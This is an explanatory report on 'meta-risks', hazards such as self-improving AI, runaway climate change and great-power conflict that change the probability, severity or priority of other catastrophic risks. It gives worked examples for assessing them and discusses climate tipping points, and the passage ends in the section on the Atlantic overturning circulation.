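# Meta-risks: how self-improving AI and climate change alter other risks, and how to assess and govern them

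## What a meta-risk is

A meta-risk is a risk whose outcome materially changes the probability, severity or priority of many other risks. Most hazards have little effect on other risks. For example, an undetected asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2060 does not change the odds of a pandemic in 2050. A lasting breakdown of international cooperation is a meta-risk. Even if the breakdown itself kills nobody, governments that no longer share outbreak data, inspect one another's weapons or negotiate over emissions are in more danger from disease, nuclear war and warming.

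The two main examples are runaway climate change, in which warming sets off processes that cause further warming, and self-improving AI, which does the research that produces more capable AI, so that each advance can lead to further ones. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. Ten hazards stood out from the 254 responses, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. Respondents also named climate change and AI, which the catalogue had left out, and the note sets these two apart for their potential to "create, modify or amplify" other hazards. These findings are expert opinion, and some rest on few responses. The unanimous judgement on armed conflict, for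 example, came from 26 people.

### Four effects on other risks

Disaster researchers break a risk into a hazard (the process that can do harm), exposure (the people and property in its way) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them easy to hurt). A meta-risk can act on any of these, most obviously by changing the risk's probability. For instance, Stauffer and colleagues expect climate change to make pandemics more likely. According to *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page from ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, AI could heighten nuclear tensions, speed up arms races, and make bioweapon attacks and large cyberattacks easier to carry out.

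A meta-risk can also make other disasters worse and recovery slower. According to Stauffer and colleagues, climate change makes infrastructure and other systems costlier to maintain and reduces the ability to deal with unrelated risks. For example, a government that has spent its reserves on drought relief has less left to repair a power grid after a solar storm. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a severe version, the "global system death spiral", in which reversing or adapting to the damage takes more energy and resources than societies can muster. They also quote a framework from Arnscheidt et al. (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, that includes latent risk, which is danger that present conditions create but that becomes active only in certain future states of the world, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe.

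A hypothetical example shows how probability and severity combine. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of striking in the next decade and would kill 20 million people, so the expected toll is 2 million. Then suppose cooperation between countries breaks down, which doubles the chance of a pandemic, and countries hoard vaccines, which doubles the deaths. The expected toll is now 20 per cent of 40 million, or 8 million, four times what it was. The same calculation is needed for every other risk that the breakdown affects, and the total can easily exceed any direct harm.

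The effect on priority is easier to miss because the other hazard can stay physically the same. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) with slow climate disasters. According to the essay, dieback of the Amazon rainforest would take decades or more than a century and might add 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming. The forest's sensitivity to heat would not depend on what happens with AI, but the benefit of protecting it would. If advanced AI led to human extinction early in that period, saving the forest would have brought people only a few years of benefit. If AI instead opened the way to a long and secure future, many more generations would live with the forest or without it, and saving it could be worth more than it seems today.

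Finally, a meta-risk can weaken the ability to assess risks at all. Civilization Emerging, a website about civilisational risk, lists a "broken information ecology" among its critical factors: disinformation, deliberately obscured signals, and important variables that nobody monitors. Stauffer and colleagues add that institutions relying on AI for decisions might fail to notice a new threat, such as the first outbreak of a pandemic.

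*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), a paper on quantitative risk management, puts this in formal terms. It separates object-level risks, which are claims about the world, from meta-level risks, which are claims about an institution's grasp of those claims. Let *p* stand for "the flood zone is about to overtop". Let *Kp* mean that the institution has endorsed *p* to the standard it requires for assurance, and *Bp* that it has adopted *p* as a working commitment. Then:

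- *p* ∧ ¬*Kp* is a certification gap: the water is at the top and nobody has certified the fact.
- *p* ∧ ¬*Bp* is an action gap: the water is at the top and the institution is not working on that basis.

Better gauges might close the certification gap without narrowing the action gap, so the paper recommends that institutions govern the two differently. A meta-risk can open such gaps for many hazards at once. For example, forged data or the closure of a shared monitoring network would remove flood warnings without changing the rivers themselves. Floods would still become more likely and more severe, because people don't prevent floods they don't foresee.

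### The basic vocabulary

Several established terms are similar to "meta-risk" but mean different things. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads through its connections and disables the whole. For example, when one bank defaults, its creditors may run short of money and call in their own loans, causing previously sound banks to fail too. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, in *Global systemic risk*, use the term broadly to cover interacting drivers, local shocks that cascade and slow stresses that wear down resilience. A banking collapse is systemic by definition, but it is a meta-risk only if it also changes many risks outside banking.

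A compound risk arises from two or more distinct events in combination. *Compound existential risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became too congested to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes, the normal safeguard, and two of them collided on the runway. ALLFED describes a slower case, in which COVID-19 restrictions kept workers at home while locusts swarmed across parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Together they strained food supplies far more than either would have alone. A meta-risk differs in that it can contribute to many such combinations. The forum entry suggests one that involves both main examples of meta-risks, in which climate change could raise international tensions and those tensions could set off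 an AI race.

The terms global catastrophic risk and existential risk describe how bad an outcome would be. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a worldwide scale, while an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. Sundaram and Mani find no settled definition of either term, and the choice of threshold greatly affects which events qualify. An early proposal set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, which COVID-19 meets with up to 20 million deaths. The more common threshold today is a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, which is at least forty times the COVID-19 death toll. Even the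 1918 influenza killed at most 5.4 per cent of the world's population. Some researchers prefer a threshold of 25 per cent, to reserve the term for events without historical precedent.

A risk's severity is distinct from how many other risks it affects and from how far it spreads. *The need for a new narrative on risk* makes the second distinction when it warns that existential and systemic risks share attributes but are not the same.

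A feedback loop is a process whose result acts back on its cause. For example, melting sea ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than ice does, and the extra heat melts more ice. This loop is called positive because it strengthens the original change. A negative loop weakens it, as when a warmer planet radiates more heat into space. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's change sustains itself and is hard to reverse. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says that coral reefs have already passed theirs and may cease to function within a decade. Feedback does not always lead to a tipping point, because negative loops can counteract a positive one for a long time.

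### Small harms and favourable effects

A meta-risk need not be catastrophic by itself. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) argues that reducing many, if not all, global catastrophic risks depends on how well people perform in groups. In a pandemic, for example, individuals must change their habits, scientists must coordinate research and states must align their policies. A slow decline in people's ability to act together would produce no casualty figures and might go unreported, but it would weaken the defence against nearly every hazard on the UN list.

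*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI in what it calls the accumulative hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, AI causes locally significant disruptions in markets, democratic institutions or social trust. These disruptions interact and weaken society's resilience. Eventually, a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread from one system to the next and may end in irreversible collapse. No step before the last is a catastrophe on its own. The hypothesis is unconfirmed and hard to test, because a society that is losing resilience can look much like one with temporary difficulties.

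The effect can also be favourable. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* expects the coming century's breakthroughs to provide powerful solutions to many of humanity's greatest challenges as well as create new dangers. AI could plausibly lower the toll of a pandemic by helping laboratories design vaccines, but also make one more likely by helping amateurs engineer pathogens. The net effect may be good for some risks and bad for others, and for a single risk it may change over time if the dangerous use arrives before the protective one. Counting only the harmful effects of a meta-risk will therefore overstate the case for preventing it, perhaps by a lot.

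### Three uses of the word

So far, this report has used "meta-risk" to mean a risk that amplifies, or sometimes dampens, other risks. The term has two other uses, which lead to different remedies.

Writers on regulation use "meta-risk" for failures in the management of risk. Braithwaite and Williams, in *Meta risk management and tax system integrity*, define meta risk management as "the risk management of risk management". Their case is the Australian Taxation Office, which already had a sophisticated system for analysing the risks it faced. They describe a further step, in which the office monitors, and tries to reshape, the risk management of the organisations it regulates. They trace the idea partly to Peter Grabosky, who wrote in 1995 about governments monitoring self-monitoring, but mainly to Christine Parker's book *The Open Corporation*, which has a chapter on "the regulation of self-regulation".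 According to *What is meta-regulation?*, the most common arrangement is for a business to write its own rules and submit them to the regulator for approval.

The regulator may trust a system that does not work. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* cites the credit crisis of 2007–2009, after which many people concluded that Britain's risk-based approach had failed to protect the public from the collapse of its banks. Such a failure overlaps with the effect on assessment described above and is related to the meta-level risks in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*. The overlap is only partial, because a tax office that misjudges one company's controls has a risk-management problem but has changed hardly any other risk.

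Civilization Emerging argues that almost all catastrophic risks come from the same "generator functions", such as perverse incentives, short-term decisions about matters with long-term consequences, and win-lose competition that becomes more destructive as technology grows more powerful. On this view, tackling the risks one at a time, for example with a treaty on emissions or AI, can slow them, but they remain inevitable until the generators change. The claim fits arms races and fossil fuels reasonably well, but it fits asteroids and volcanoes badly, except as an explanation of why societies are so poorly prepared for them. The site only outlines the claim and doesn't show how much of each risk the shared causes explain. A shared cause also differs from an amplifier. Climate change, for example, may result from bad incentives and then worsen conflicts that have quite different origins.

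### "Threat multiplier" and "risk factor"

The term "meta-risk" is not standardised. Some researchers described a "meta risk concern" in interviews about self-improving AI, but most people who work on these questions use other terms for much the same idea.

The best-known term is "threat multiplier". In September 2006 the CNA Corporation, an American defence research organisation, brought together 11 retired generals and admirals to study climate change. After eight months, as the Wilson Center records, they reported that it "acts as a threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions. Sherri Goodman led the board and later used the phrase before the Senate Budget Committee in *The Cost of Inaction* (Goodman, 2014). *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023) traces the phrase's spread through military, policy and academic circles and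 acknowledges that it is debated. Because the phrase was coined under Goodman's leadership, she has an interest in this account of its influence. The metaphor is also limited, because a multiplier only enlarges existing threats, while climate change and AI may create new ones.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "risk factor" to mean something that raises existential risk, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe by itself. ALLFED uses "risk factor" and "threat multiplier" interchangeably and gives climate change and AI as examples. "Meta-risk" is somewhat broader than either term because it also covers favourable effects, changes in priority, and effects on risks that fall well short of existential.

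The definition's weak point is that "materially" and "many" have no agreed thresholds. Even the asteroid is not a clear case. It changes no other risks before impact, but afterwards a global dust cloud could ruin harvests, and food shortages make nuclear-armed states more dangerous. Any large enough disaster changes other risks to some extent, so whether something counts as a meta-risk depends on how many other risks it changes and by how much.

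## Testing whether a risk changes other risks

Whether something is a meta-risk depends on how different other risks would be with it and without it. Call the candidate M and any other risk R. The test has five steps:

1. List the other risks, and give each a period and a threshold of harm. "A pandemic that kills at least 10 million people before 2050" is specific enough to have a probability, whereas "disease" is not.
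2. For each risk, estimate how likely it is if M occurs and how likely it is if M does not.
3. Check that M causes the difference, since two things can go together without either affecting the other.
4. Multiply each difference by the probability of M, and add up the results.
5. Check that no catastrophe appears twice under different names.

M adds P(M) × [P(R | M) − P(R | not M)] to the probability of R, where P(R | M) is the probability of R given that M occurs. The formula includes P(M) because M may never happen. A disaster that would double every other risk but has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring adds almost nothing to them today. Economists make a similar comparison when they measure how much larger the financial system's potential losses are when one bank is in distress.

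### A worked example

Suppose M has a 20 per cent chance of occurring by 2050, and there are three other risks to consider.

| Risk | Probability with M | Probability without M | Difference | Added by M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 6% | 2% | +4 points | +0.8 points |
| R2 | 4% | 3% | +1 point | +0.2 points |
| R3 | 1% | 2% | −1 point | −0.2 points |
| Total | | | +4 points | +0.8 points |

The overall probability of R1 is (0.2 × 6 per cent) + (0.8 × 2 per cent), or 2.8 per cent. If M were impossible, it would be 2 per cent, so M adds 0.8 percentage points. M also adds 0.2 points to R2 and subtracts 0.2 points from R3, so its net effect across the three risks is an increase of 0.8 points.

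A government deciding today whether to prevent M should use the 0.8 figure, because M might not happen even if the government does nothing. If M happens, a government dealing with the aftermath should use the 4-point difference.

The total treats all three catastrophes as equally bad. But if R1 would kill 10 million people and R2 a billion, M adds 80,000 expected deaths through R1 (0.8 per cent of 10 million) and 2 million through R2 (0.2 per cent of a billion). The smaller change in probability then adds 25 times as many expected deaths. If M also makes a disaster deadlier, that disaster's death toll must also be estimated both with and without M.

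Adding probabilities gives the expected number of catastrophes, which is slightly different from the chance of suffering at least one. That chance depends on whether the risks tend to strike together. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, Toby Ord recommends in *The Precipice* (2020), his survey of existential risks, assuming in turn that the risks are independent, fully correlated and fully anticorrelated, to see how much the answer changes. In the example, M raises the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points if the three risks are otherwise independent, 0.6 if they coincide as often as possible, and 0.8 if they never coincide. The assumption changes the answer by a quarter at most, but it would matter more if the probabilities were larger.

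### Causes and correlations

The comparison can mislead badly when something else affects both M and R. Suppose M is the collapse of a trade agreement between two blocs, R is a war between them, and the collapse has no effect on the chance of war. Relations are equally likely to be hostile or calm. In hostile times, the agreement has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing and the chance of war is 8 per cent. In calm times, the figures are 10 per cent and 2 per cent.

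Most collapses then happen in hostile times. As a result, the chance of war is 6.5 per cent when the agreement collapses and 4.6 per cent when it survives. Rescuing the agreement would not prevent any wars, but a careless assessor would blame the collapse for the difference of almost 2 percentage points.

The solution is to compare cases with similar background conditions. In hostile times, the chance of war is 8 per cent whether or not the agreement collapses, so the apparent effect disappears. Real cases are rarely this easy to separate, and unprecedented events have no past cases to compare. An assessor then has to describe how M would change R, ask whether each step would happen without M, and rely on expert judgement for the size of the effect.

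### Factors that come in degrees

So far, M either happens or doesn't, but many candidates for M, such as hostility between states, are always present to some degree. Ord handles these by treating existential risk as a function of the risk factor's level. The same approach works for factors that make an existential catastrophe less likely, which *Existential risk factor*, a short reference entry, calls security factors. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk.

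Let X be an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years and *f* the level of the factor, so that P(X | *f*) is the risk at that level. An assessor can then calculate three things:

- **What the present level adds:** P(X | *f* now) − P(X | *f* at its minimum).
- **How much worse it could get:** P(X | *f* at its maximum) − P(X | *f* now).
- **Sensitivity at the margin:** the slope of P(X | *f*) at the present level, which gives the effect of a small change.

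For example, suppose hostility between states runs from 0 to 10 and now stands at 4. Existential risk is 5 per cent at level 0, 6 per cent at level 4, 6.5 per cent at level 5 and 15 per cent at level 10. Present hostility adds only 1 percentage point, so someone who looked at that figure alone might ignore hostility. But a rise to the maximum would add 9 points, and even one step up would add half a point. In this case, the best policy may be one that stops hostility from rising, even if it produces no visible improvement.

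Ord adapted the idea from public health, where researchers can count deaths by disease or ask how many deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked. He asks how much existential risk over the next century would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war", and answers that it might be a tenth. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. In *#72*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) quote his conclusion that this is much more than all natural risks combined. Ord argues in the interview that natural risks must total less than about one in 2,000 per century, because humanity has survived them for some 2,000 centuries.

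The words "if you knew" are a problem for the estimate. Someone who learned that the great powers would stay at peace for a century would also learn about the conditions behind that peace. Leaders were probably more cautious than expected, and agreements on weapons or AI were probably easier to reach. Those conditions would account for some of the estimated one-tenth reduction in risk, so a policy that prevented war by deterrence alone, without reducing mistrust, would remove less than a tenth of the risk.

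Ord's estimate for AI is conditional, but it covers only the direct danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50 per cent chance of something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if that happens, a 20 per cent chance that humanity loses control of its future, for a combined chance of 10 per cent. To test whether AI is a meta-risk, an assessor would also need pairs of estimates for other risks, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic with and without advanced AI.

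### Great-power war

The *Great power conflict report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, calls conflict between great powers a risk factor that plausibly makes many other bad outcomes more likely. Its author, Stephen Clare, built a model of these effects in 2022 that covers the United States, China, India and Russia. He put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35 per cent, the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10 per cent, and the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1 to 2 per cent. Clare does not consider these numbers robust and expects further research to change some of the model's inputs tenfold.

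The model has three pathways. Tension between the powers can increase other risks even without a war. A war can directly cause the catastrophe. A war can also leave the world weaker and more vulnerable to later risks.

Clare begins his account of war itself with the Second World War, which killed about 75 million people, or 3 per cent of humanity. A war would have to be about thirty times as severe to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons might do it, but he gives a large nuclear exchange only about a 5 per cent chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. More than 99 per cent of the risk in his model comes from weapons that do not yet exist.

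Clare makes the comparison that the test requires, estimating the risks from these future weapons in a century with a great-power war and in one without. He thinks it more likely than not that somebody will invent transformative new weapons. He puts the chance that a state then deploys them at 30 to 70 per cent with a war and 5 to 30 per cent without. He puts the chance that deployment leads to an existential catastrophe at 0.5 to 25 per cent with a war and 0.1 to 15 per cent without.

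These ranges are too wide to give a single answer, but illustrative values from within them show how to do the calculation. Suppose the chance of invention is 60 per cent with or without a war. With a war, suppose the chance of deployment is 50 per cent and the chance that it proves catastrophic is 8 per cent, so the risk is 2.4 per cent. Without a war, suppose these chances are 15 and 3 per cent, so the risk is 0.27 per cent. If the chance of war is 35 per cent, the overall risk is about 1 per cent. The risk would still be 0.27 per cent if war were certain not to happen, so the possibility of war adds only about 0.75 percentage points.

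Clare finds much less danger in the aftermath. He gives a victor a 1 per cent chance of establishing global totalitarian rule, and such a regime a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, or 1 in 10,000 altogether. He thinks the chance that a second disaster destroys a weakened humanity is about the same, partly because he expects recovery to be quick. Some readers objected that dangerous technologies could arrive during the recovery and that a damaged world would handle them worse. Clare agreed that he had been assuming these technologies would not arrive until after the recovery, and that this was questionable.

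Great-power war is a meta-risk mainly because tension between the powers affects risks that have nothing to do with fighting. Clare cites efforts to reach a strong treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia reportedly obstructed, and expects tension to do similar harm to cooperation on pandemics, new technologies and climate change. Fear of war also leads governments to take more chances with new weapons, which can cause accidents in peacetime.

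But Clare left this pathway out of his calculations because he could not tell how large the effects were, or even whether tension increases risk on balance. Countries that don't cooperate try a wider range of policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. For instance, COVID-19 might have been worse if every government had copied the American response. Rivals also invest in defences, which can protect against accidents as well as attacks.

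The 1 to 2 per cent is therefore mostly an estimate of the harm that future weapons would do. It provides almost no evidence about how much great-power rivalry changes the risk of a natural pandemic or of extreme warming. Clare notes that his total fits well with Ord's figure, but he had read Ord's book, so the agreement only weakly supports either estimate. Great-power conflict seems to pass the test on breadth, since it plausibly affects many kinds of risk, but the size of most of those effects is unknown.

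Several academics Clare consulted disliked the model because it simplifies too much. For example, it has no feedback loops, even though new weapons can increase tension, which can speed up work on more weapons. AI might be part of such a loop. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* suggests that international competition in advanced AI may increase the danger of war, and according to Clare, the fear of war would in turn speed up the development of military AI.

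### Looking for warning signs instead

An assessor who cannot estimate probabilities might look for features that dangerous hazards share. Stauffer and colleagues, who wrote their 2023 briefing note with a co-author from the International Science Council, list ten characteristics of hazards that can escalate into a global catastrophe:

- exponential growth and self-propagation
- a global scope
- severe and rapid cascades across sectors and regions
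- irreversible shifts in social and economic systems
- harm that exceeds the capacity to respond and recover
- erosion of trust and cooperation
- uncertainty and complexity
- effects that cross borders, so that governments share responsibility
- technological origins, in many cases
- novelty, or a source in continuing technological development.

Two of these characteristics are directly relevant to whether a hazard changes other risks: harm that exceeds the capacity to respond, and the erosion of trust and cooperation. Most of the others describe how large, fast or unpredictable a hazard is, and a catastrophe can be all three without affecting other risks much.

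The ten characteristics are also unsuitable as criteria that a hazard must meet. Stauffer and colleagues first chose the hazards according to how strongly survey respondents agreed about them, then inferred what the chosen hazards had in common. They excluded flash floods because 38 respondents said that these could escalate and 39 said that they could not. They do not report checking whether the rejected hazards lack the ten characteristics, and some clearly have a few of them. Droughts, for example, are complex and often cross borders. They also included volcanic gases, which lack one of the ten characteristics, a technological origin.

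### Tests that everything passes

If the test counts any effect on any other risk, every hazard will pass. For example, a flash flood occupies ambulances, which makes a factory fire on the same day slightly deadlier. Assessors therefore need thresholds, and they should set them before seeing the results so that they can't adjust them to include a risk they favour.

For example, an assessor might require M to change the probability of at least a quarter of the listed risks, each by at least a quarter of its original value. In the worked example, M triples R1, raises R2 by a third and halves R3, so it passes easily. The flash flood would fail. The assessor should also set a minimum change in percentage points, because a risk that doubles from one in a billion to two in a billion is still negligible. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but readers can see them and try others.

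Both increases and decreases in other risks should count toward the thresholds. If M raised ten risks and lowered ten others by the same amount, its net effect would be zero, but anyone preparing for one of those twenty risks would still need to know whether M was likely to happen. Whether M is a meta-risk therefore depends on the gross changes, while the net effect, weighted by severity, matters for deciding whether to prevent it.

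### One catastrophe counted twice

Suppose competition over AI leads to a war, and during the war one side deploys an AI system it cannot control. An assessor could reasonably list the resulting catastrophe under AI, war or international tension, but listing it under all three and adding up the entries would count it three times.

The same mistake is easy to make with Ord's figures. His 1.7 points for great-power war are already part of the one-in-six total, within his estimates for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons and other risks, so adding war to the list as a separate item would count this risk twice. Similarly, deaths from smoking are already counted among deaths from cancer and heart disease.

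The contributions of different factors can also add up to more than the total risk. Suppose the only danger is a catastrophe that requires both a war and an engineered pathogen, and its probability is 1 per cent. Ending either war or the engineering of pathogens would remove the whole risk, so each factor contributes 1 per cent and the contributions add up to 2 per cent. An assessor can therefore use these contributions to compare individual policies, but can't treat them as shares of a total.

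Overlapping hazard lists cause a similar problem. The ten hazards that Stauffer and colleagues singled out include nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, international armed conflict, and environmental degradation from conflict. A nuclear war would belong under all four. If M raised the chance of nuclear war from 1 to 2 per cent, a careless assessor could add up the four entries and report an increase of 4 points instead of 1. One solution is to list only final outcomes, such as a famine that kills a tenth of humanity, and to treat wars and arms races as causes of those outcomes. Another is to put each catastrophe under a single heading according to a fixed rule, such as its first cause.

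### Lists that treat risks as independent

A list that gives each hazard a separate probability can completely hide a meta-risk. Suppose a meta-risk, M, has a 10 per cent chance of occurring. A global harvest failure and a severe epidemic each have a 10 per cent chance if M occurs and a 1 per cent chance if it does not, and M is the only link between them. The list would give each hazard a probability of 1.9 per cent. A reader could not tell from that figure that nearly half of each hazard's probability is due to M, or that preventing M would reduce both risks.

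The chance of suffering both hazards is about 1 in 900, because M makes both more likely at the same time. Multiplying their probabilities, as if they were independent, gives only about 1 in 2,800, roughly a third of the correct figure. This error matters most for emergency planning, since a country with enough food reserves and hospital beds for either disaster may not have enough for both. Assuming independence also slightly overstates the chance that at least one happens.

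A list of risks may not include the meta-risk. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the UN catalogue probably omitted climate change because it is a collection of many hazards. An assessor who went through the catalogue line by line would have found heatwaves, floods and crop failures, but not climate change, which is a major cause of all three.

### Whether every risk is a meta-risk

Any large disaster changes other risks to some extent, so "meta-risk" might seem to be just another word for risk. Ord accepts much of the premise. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks, and he counts many lesser catastrophes as risk factors because they would leave the world more vulnerable.

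But even if every risk affects others, some may affect far more of them, and far more strongly. Nearly every illness makes a patient a little more vulnerable to others, but doctors have good reason to single out those that disable the immune system. A flash flood changes a few local risks for a few weeks, while a lasting breakdown of cooperation between great powers could change dozens of risks around the world for decades. Ord himself thinks there are probably only a few important risk factors.

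This answer works only if the effects are very uneven. If twenty hazards all affected one another about equally, singling out two of them would be arbitrary. Counting the connections between hazards cannot settle the matter, because a connection may be weak or, as with Clare's pathway for tension, may reduce some risks while increasing others. The case for treating climate change and self-improving AI as special therefore depends on tracing how each would change particular risks, and by how much.

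## Tracing what runaway climate change would do to other risks

"Runaway climate change" can mean two things. In a true runaway greenhouse, the planet heats until its oceans boil away. Physicists think human emissions are very unlikely to cause this. The more realistic danger is a chain of tipping points that commits the planet to much more warming than emissions would cause on their own. An assessor has to estimate how much warming such a chain could add, then how that warming would affect food supplies, conflict, migration, disease and governments' ability to cope.

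### The feedback formula

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would directly warm the planet by about 1.2°C, according to Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk that updates the estimates in his book. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and warming also melts ice and alters clouds. Let *g* be the share of any warming that these feedbacks return as further warming. Then:

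warming = direct warming / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.6, the first 1.2°C causes another 0.72°C, which causes another 0.43°C, and so on. The additions shrink each time and the total comes to 3°C, so a feedback can more than double the warming without running away. The additions stop shrinking only if *g* is 1 or more, in which case the warming continues until something changes *g*.

The formula also shows why the worst cases are hard to rule out. Raising *g* from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1°C to the total, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 6°C. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, considered it likely that a doubling would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, which implies a *g* between 0.2 and 0.73. The panel has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, or a *g* between 0.52 and 0.7.

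These estimates leave out the slowest feedbacks. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that a doubling might eventually cause about 8°C of warming once ice sheets and vegetation have fully responded. That would put *g* at 0.85, still below 1. However, the formula treats *g* as constant, whereas the strength of a feedback changes at a tipping point.

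### A true runaway greenhouse

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount back to space as heat. If the surface warms, the Earth normally radiates more, which restores the balance. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains how this restoring effect can fail. In a very hot, steamy atmosphere, only the upper layers can radiate to space, and their temperature no longer depends on the surface temperature. Further heating evaporates more water but doesn't increase the heat radiated to space.

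Such an atmosphere can radiate at most around 300 watts of heat per square metre. If the planet absorbs more than that, the ocean evaporates as the surface warms to about 1,400 K (roughly 1,100°C).

Carbon dioxide warms the surface but does not bring in more sunlight, so Goldblatt and Watson conclude that adding it is very unlikely to trigger a runaway greenhouse effect. The planet would have to absorb about 45 more watts per square metre to reach the lowest estimate they consider for the runaway limit. Replacing all land with darker ocean would add 5 watts per square metre, and removing every low cloud would add 25.

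Later calculations suggested a thinner margin. Goldblatt, Robinson and Zahnle (2013), in *Low Simulated Radiation Limit for Runaway Greenhouse Climates*, put the radiation limit at 282 watts per square metre and found that a steam atmosphere would absorb 294. A planet receiving Earth's present sunlight could therefore stay in a runaway state once it entered one, but they thought human emissions were probably insufficient to trigger it.

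Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, increased the sunlight in steps in a three-dimensional climate model, which can represent clouds and winds. With the Earth's continents and 376 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the runaway began at 375 watts per square metre, about 10 per cent more than the 340 watts the Earth receives. Without carbon dioxide, it began at 400. Carbon dioxide lowered the threshold, but the researchers were studying how the climate changes during a runaway and did not try to find the exact threshold.

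The best-known warning of a runaway came from the climate scientist James Hansen, who wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would make a Venus-like outcome "a dead certainty". *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), which Hansen co-wrote, concludes instead that no plausible human-made increase in greenhouse gases would cause a full runaway. Venus-like conditions would probably require a brighter sun, which is a few billion years away.

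Goldblatt and Watson are less confident about ruling out a "moist greenhouse", a stable climate far hotter than today's. Reaching it with carbon dioxide alone would take more than 10,000 parts per million, about 24 times the 2024 level of 422.5. They say nobody understands clouds and humidity in such climates well enough to rule out a full runaway completely. The probability is therefore small but unquantified, and most of the practical concern is about tipping points at much lower temperatures.

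### Tipping points and their thresholds

The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025 Summary* (2025) gives the warming above pre-industrial levels at which several large systems are likely to tip. Global Tipping Points, the community of scientists behind the full report, also rates its confidence that each system has a tipping point. The timescales below are central estimates, with wide ranges, from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2022).

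| System | Likely threshold | Time to unfold | Confidence that it can tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C | about 10 years | high |
| Greenland ice sheet | around 1.5°C | about 10,000 years | high |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | around 1.5°C | about 2,000 years | high |
| Sinking of water in the North Atlantic's subpolar gyre | around 1.5°C | about 10 years | medium |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | around 2°C | about 50 years | medium |
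| Amazon rainforest | below 2°C with deforestation | about 100 years | high for local dieback, low for the continent |

In the last column, high confidence means that a system can tip under plausible future conditions, within centuries to millennia, not that it will tip.

The thresholds are also uncertain. Ripple and colleagues give a range of 0.8 to 3.4°C for Greenland, so the ice sheet may already have passed its threshold or be far from it. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 1.5°C for coral reefs and puts current warming at about 1.35°C, above the central estimate for the threshold.

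The effects of climate change on other risks depend as much on timescales as on thresholds. The collapse of the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by metres, but mostly over many centuries, so it would have little effect on the chance of a war in 2060. A slow system can also survive a temporary overshoot of its threshold if temperatures fall soon enough, while a fast one might not.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

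Of the systems in the table, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) probably has the greatest potential to alter other risks this century. It carries warm, salty surface water north, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater can dilute the northern water until it is too light to sink. The current then weakens and carries less salt north, which makes the water there even lighter. According to the University of Exeter, a collapse would "radically undermine global food and water security" and bring severe winters to north-west Europe.

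The Exeter summary lists the AMOC as "at risk of collapse below 2°C". The detailed chapter by Global Tipping Points is more cautious. It does not rule out tipping at current warming, but concludes that there are too few models and observations to estimate how likely this is. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

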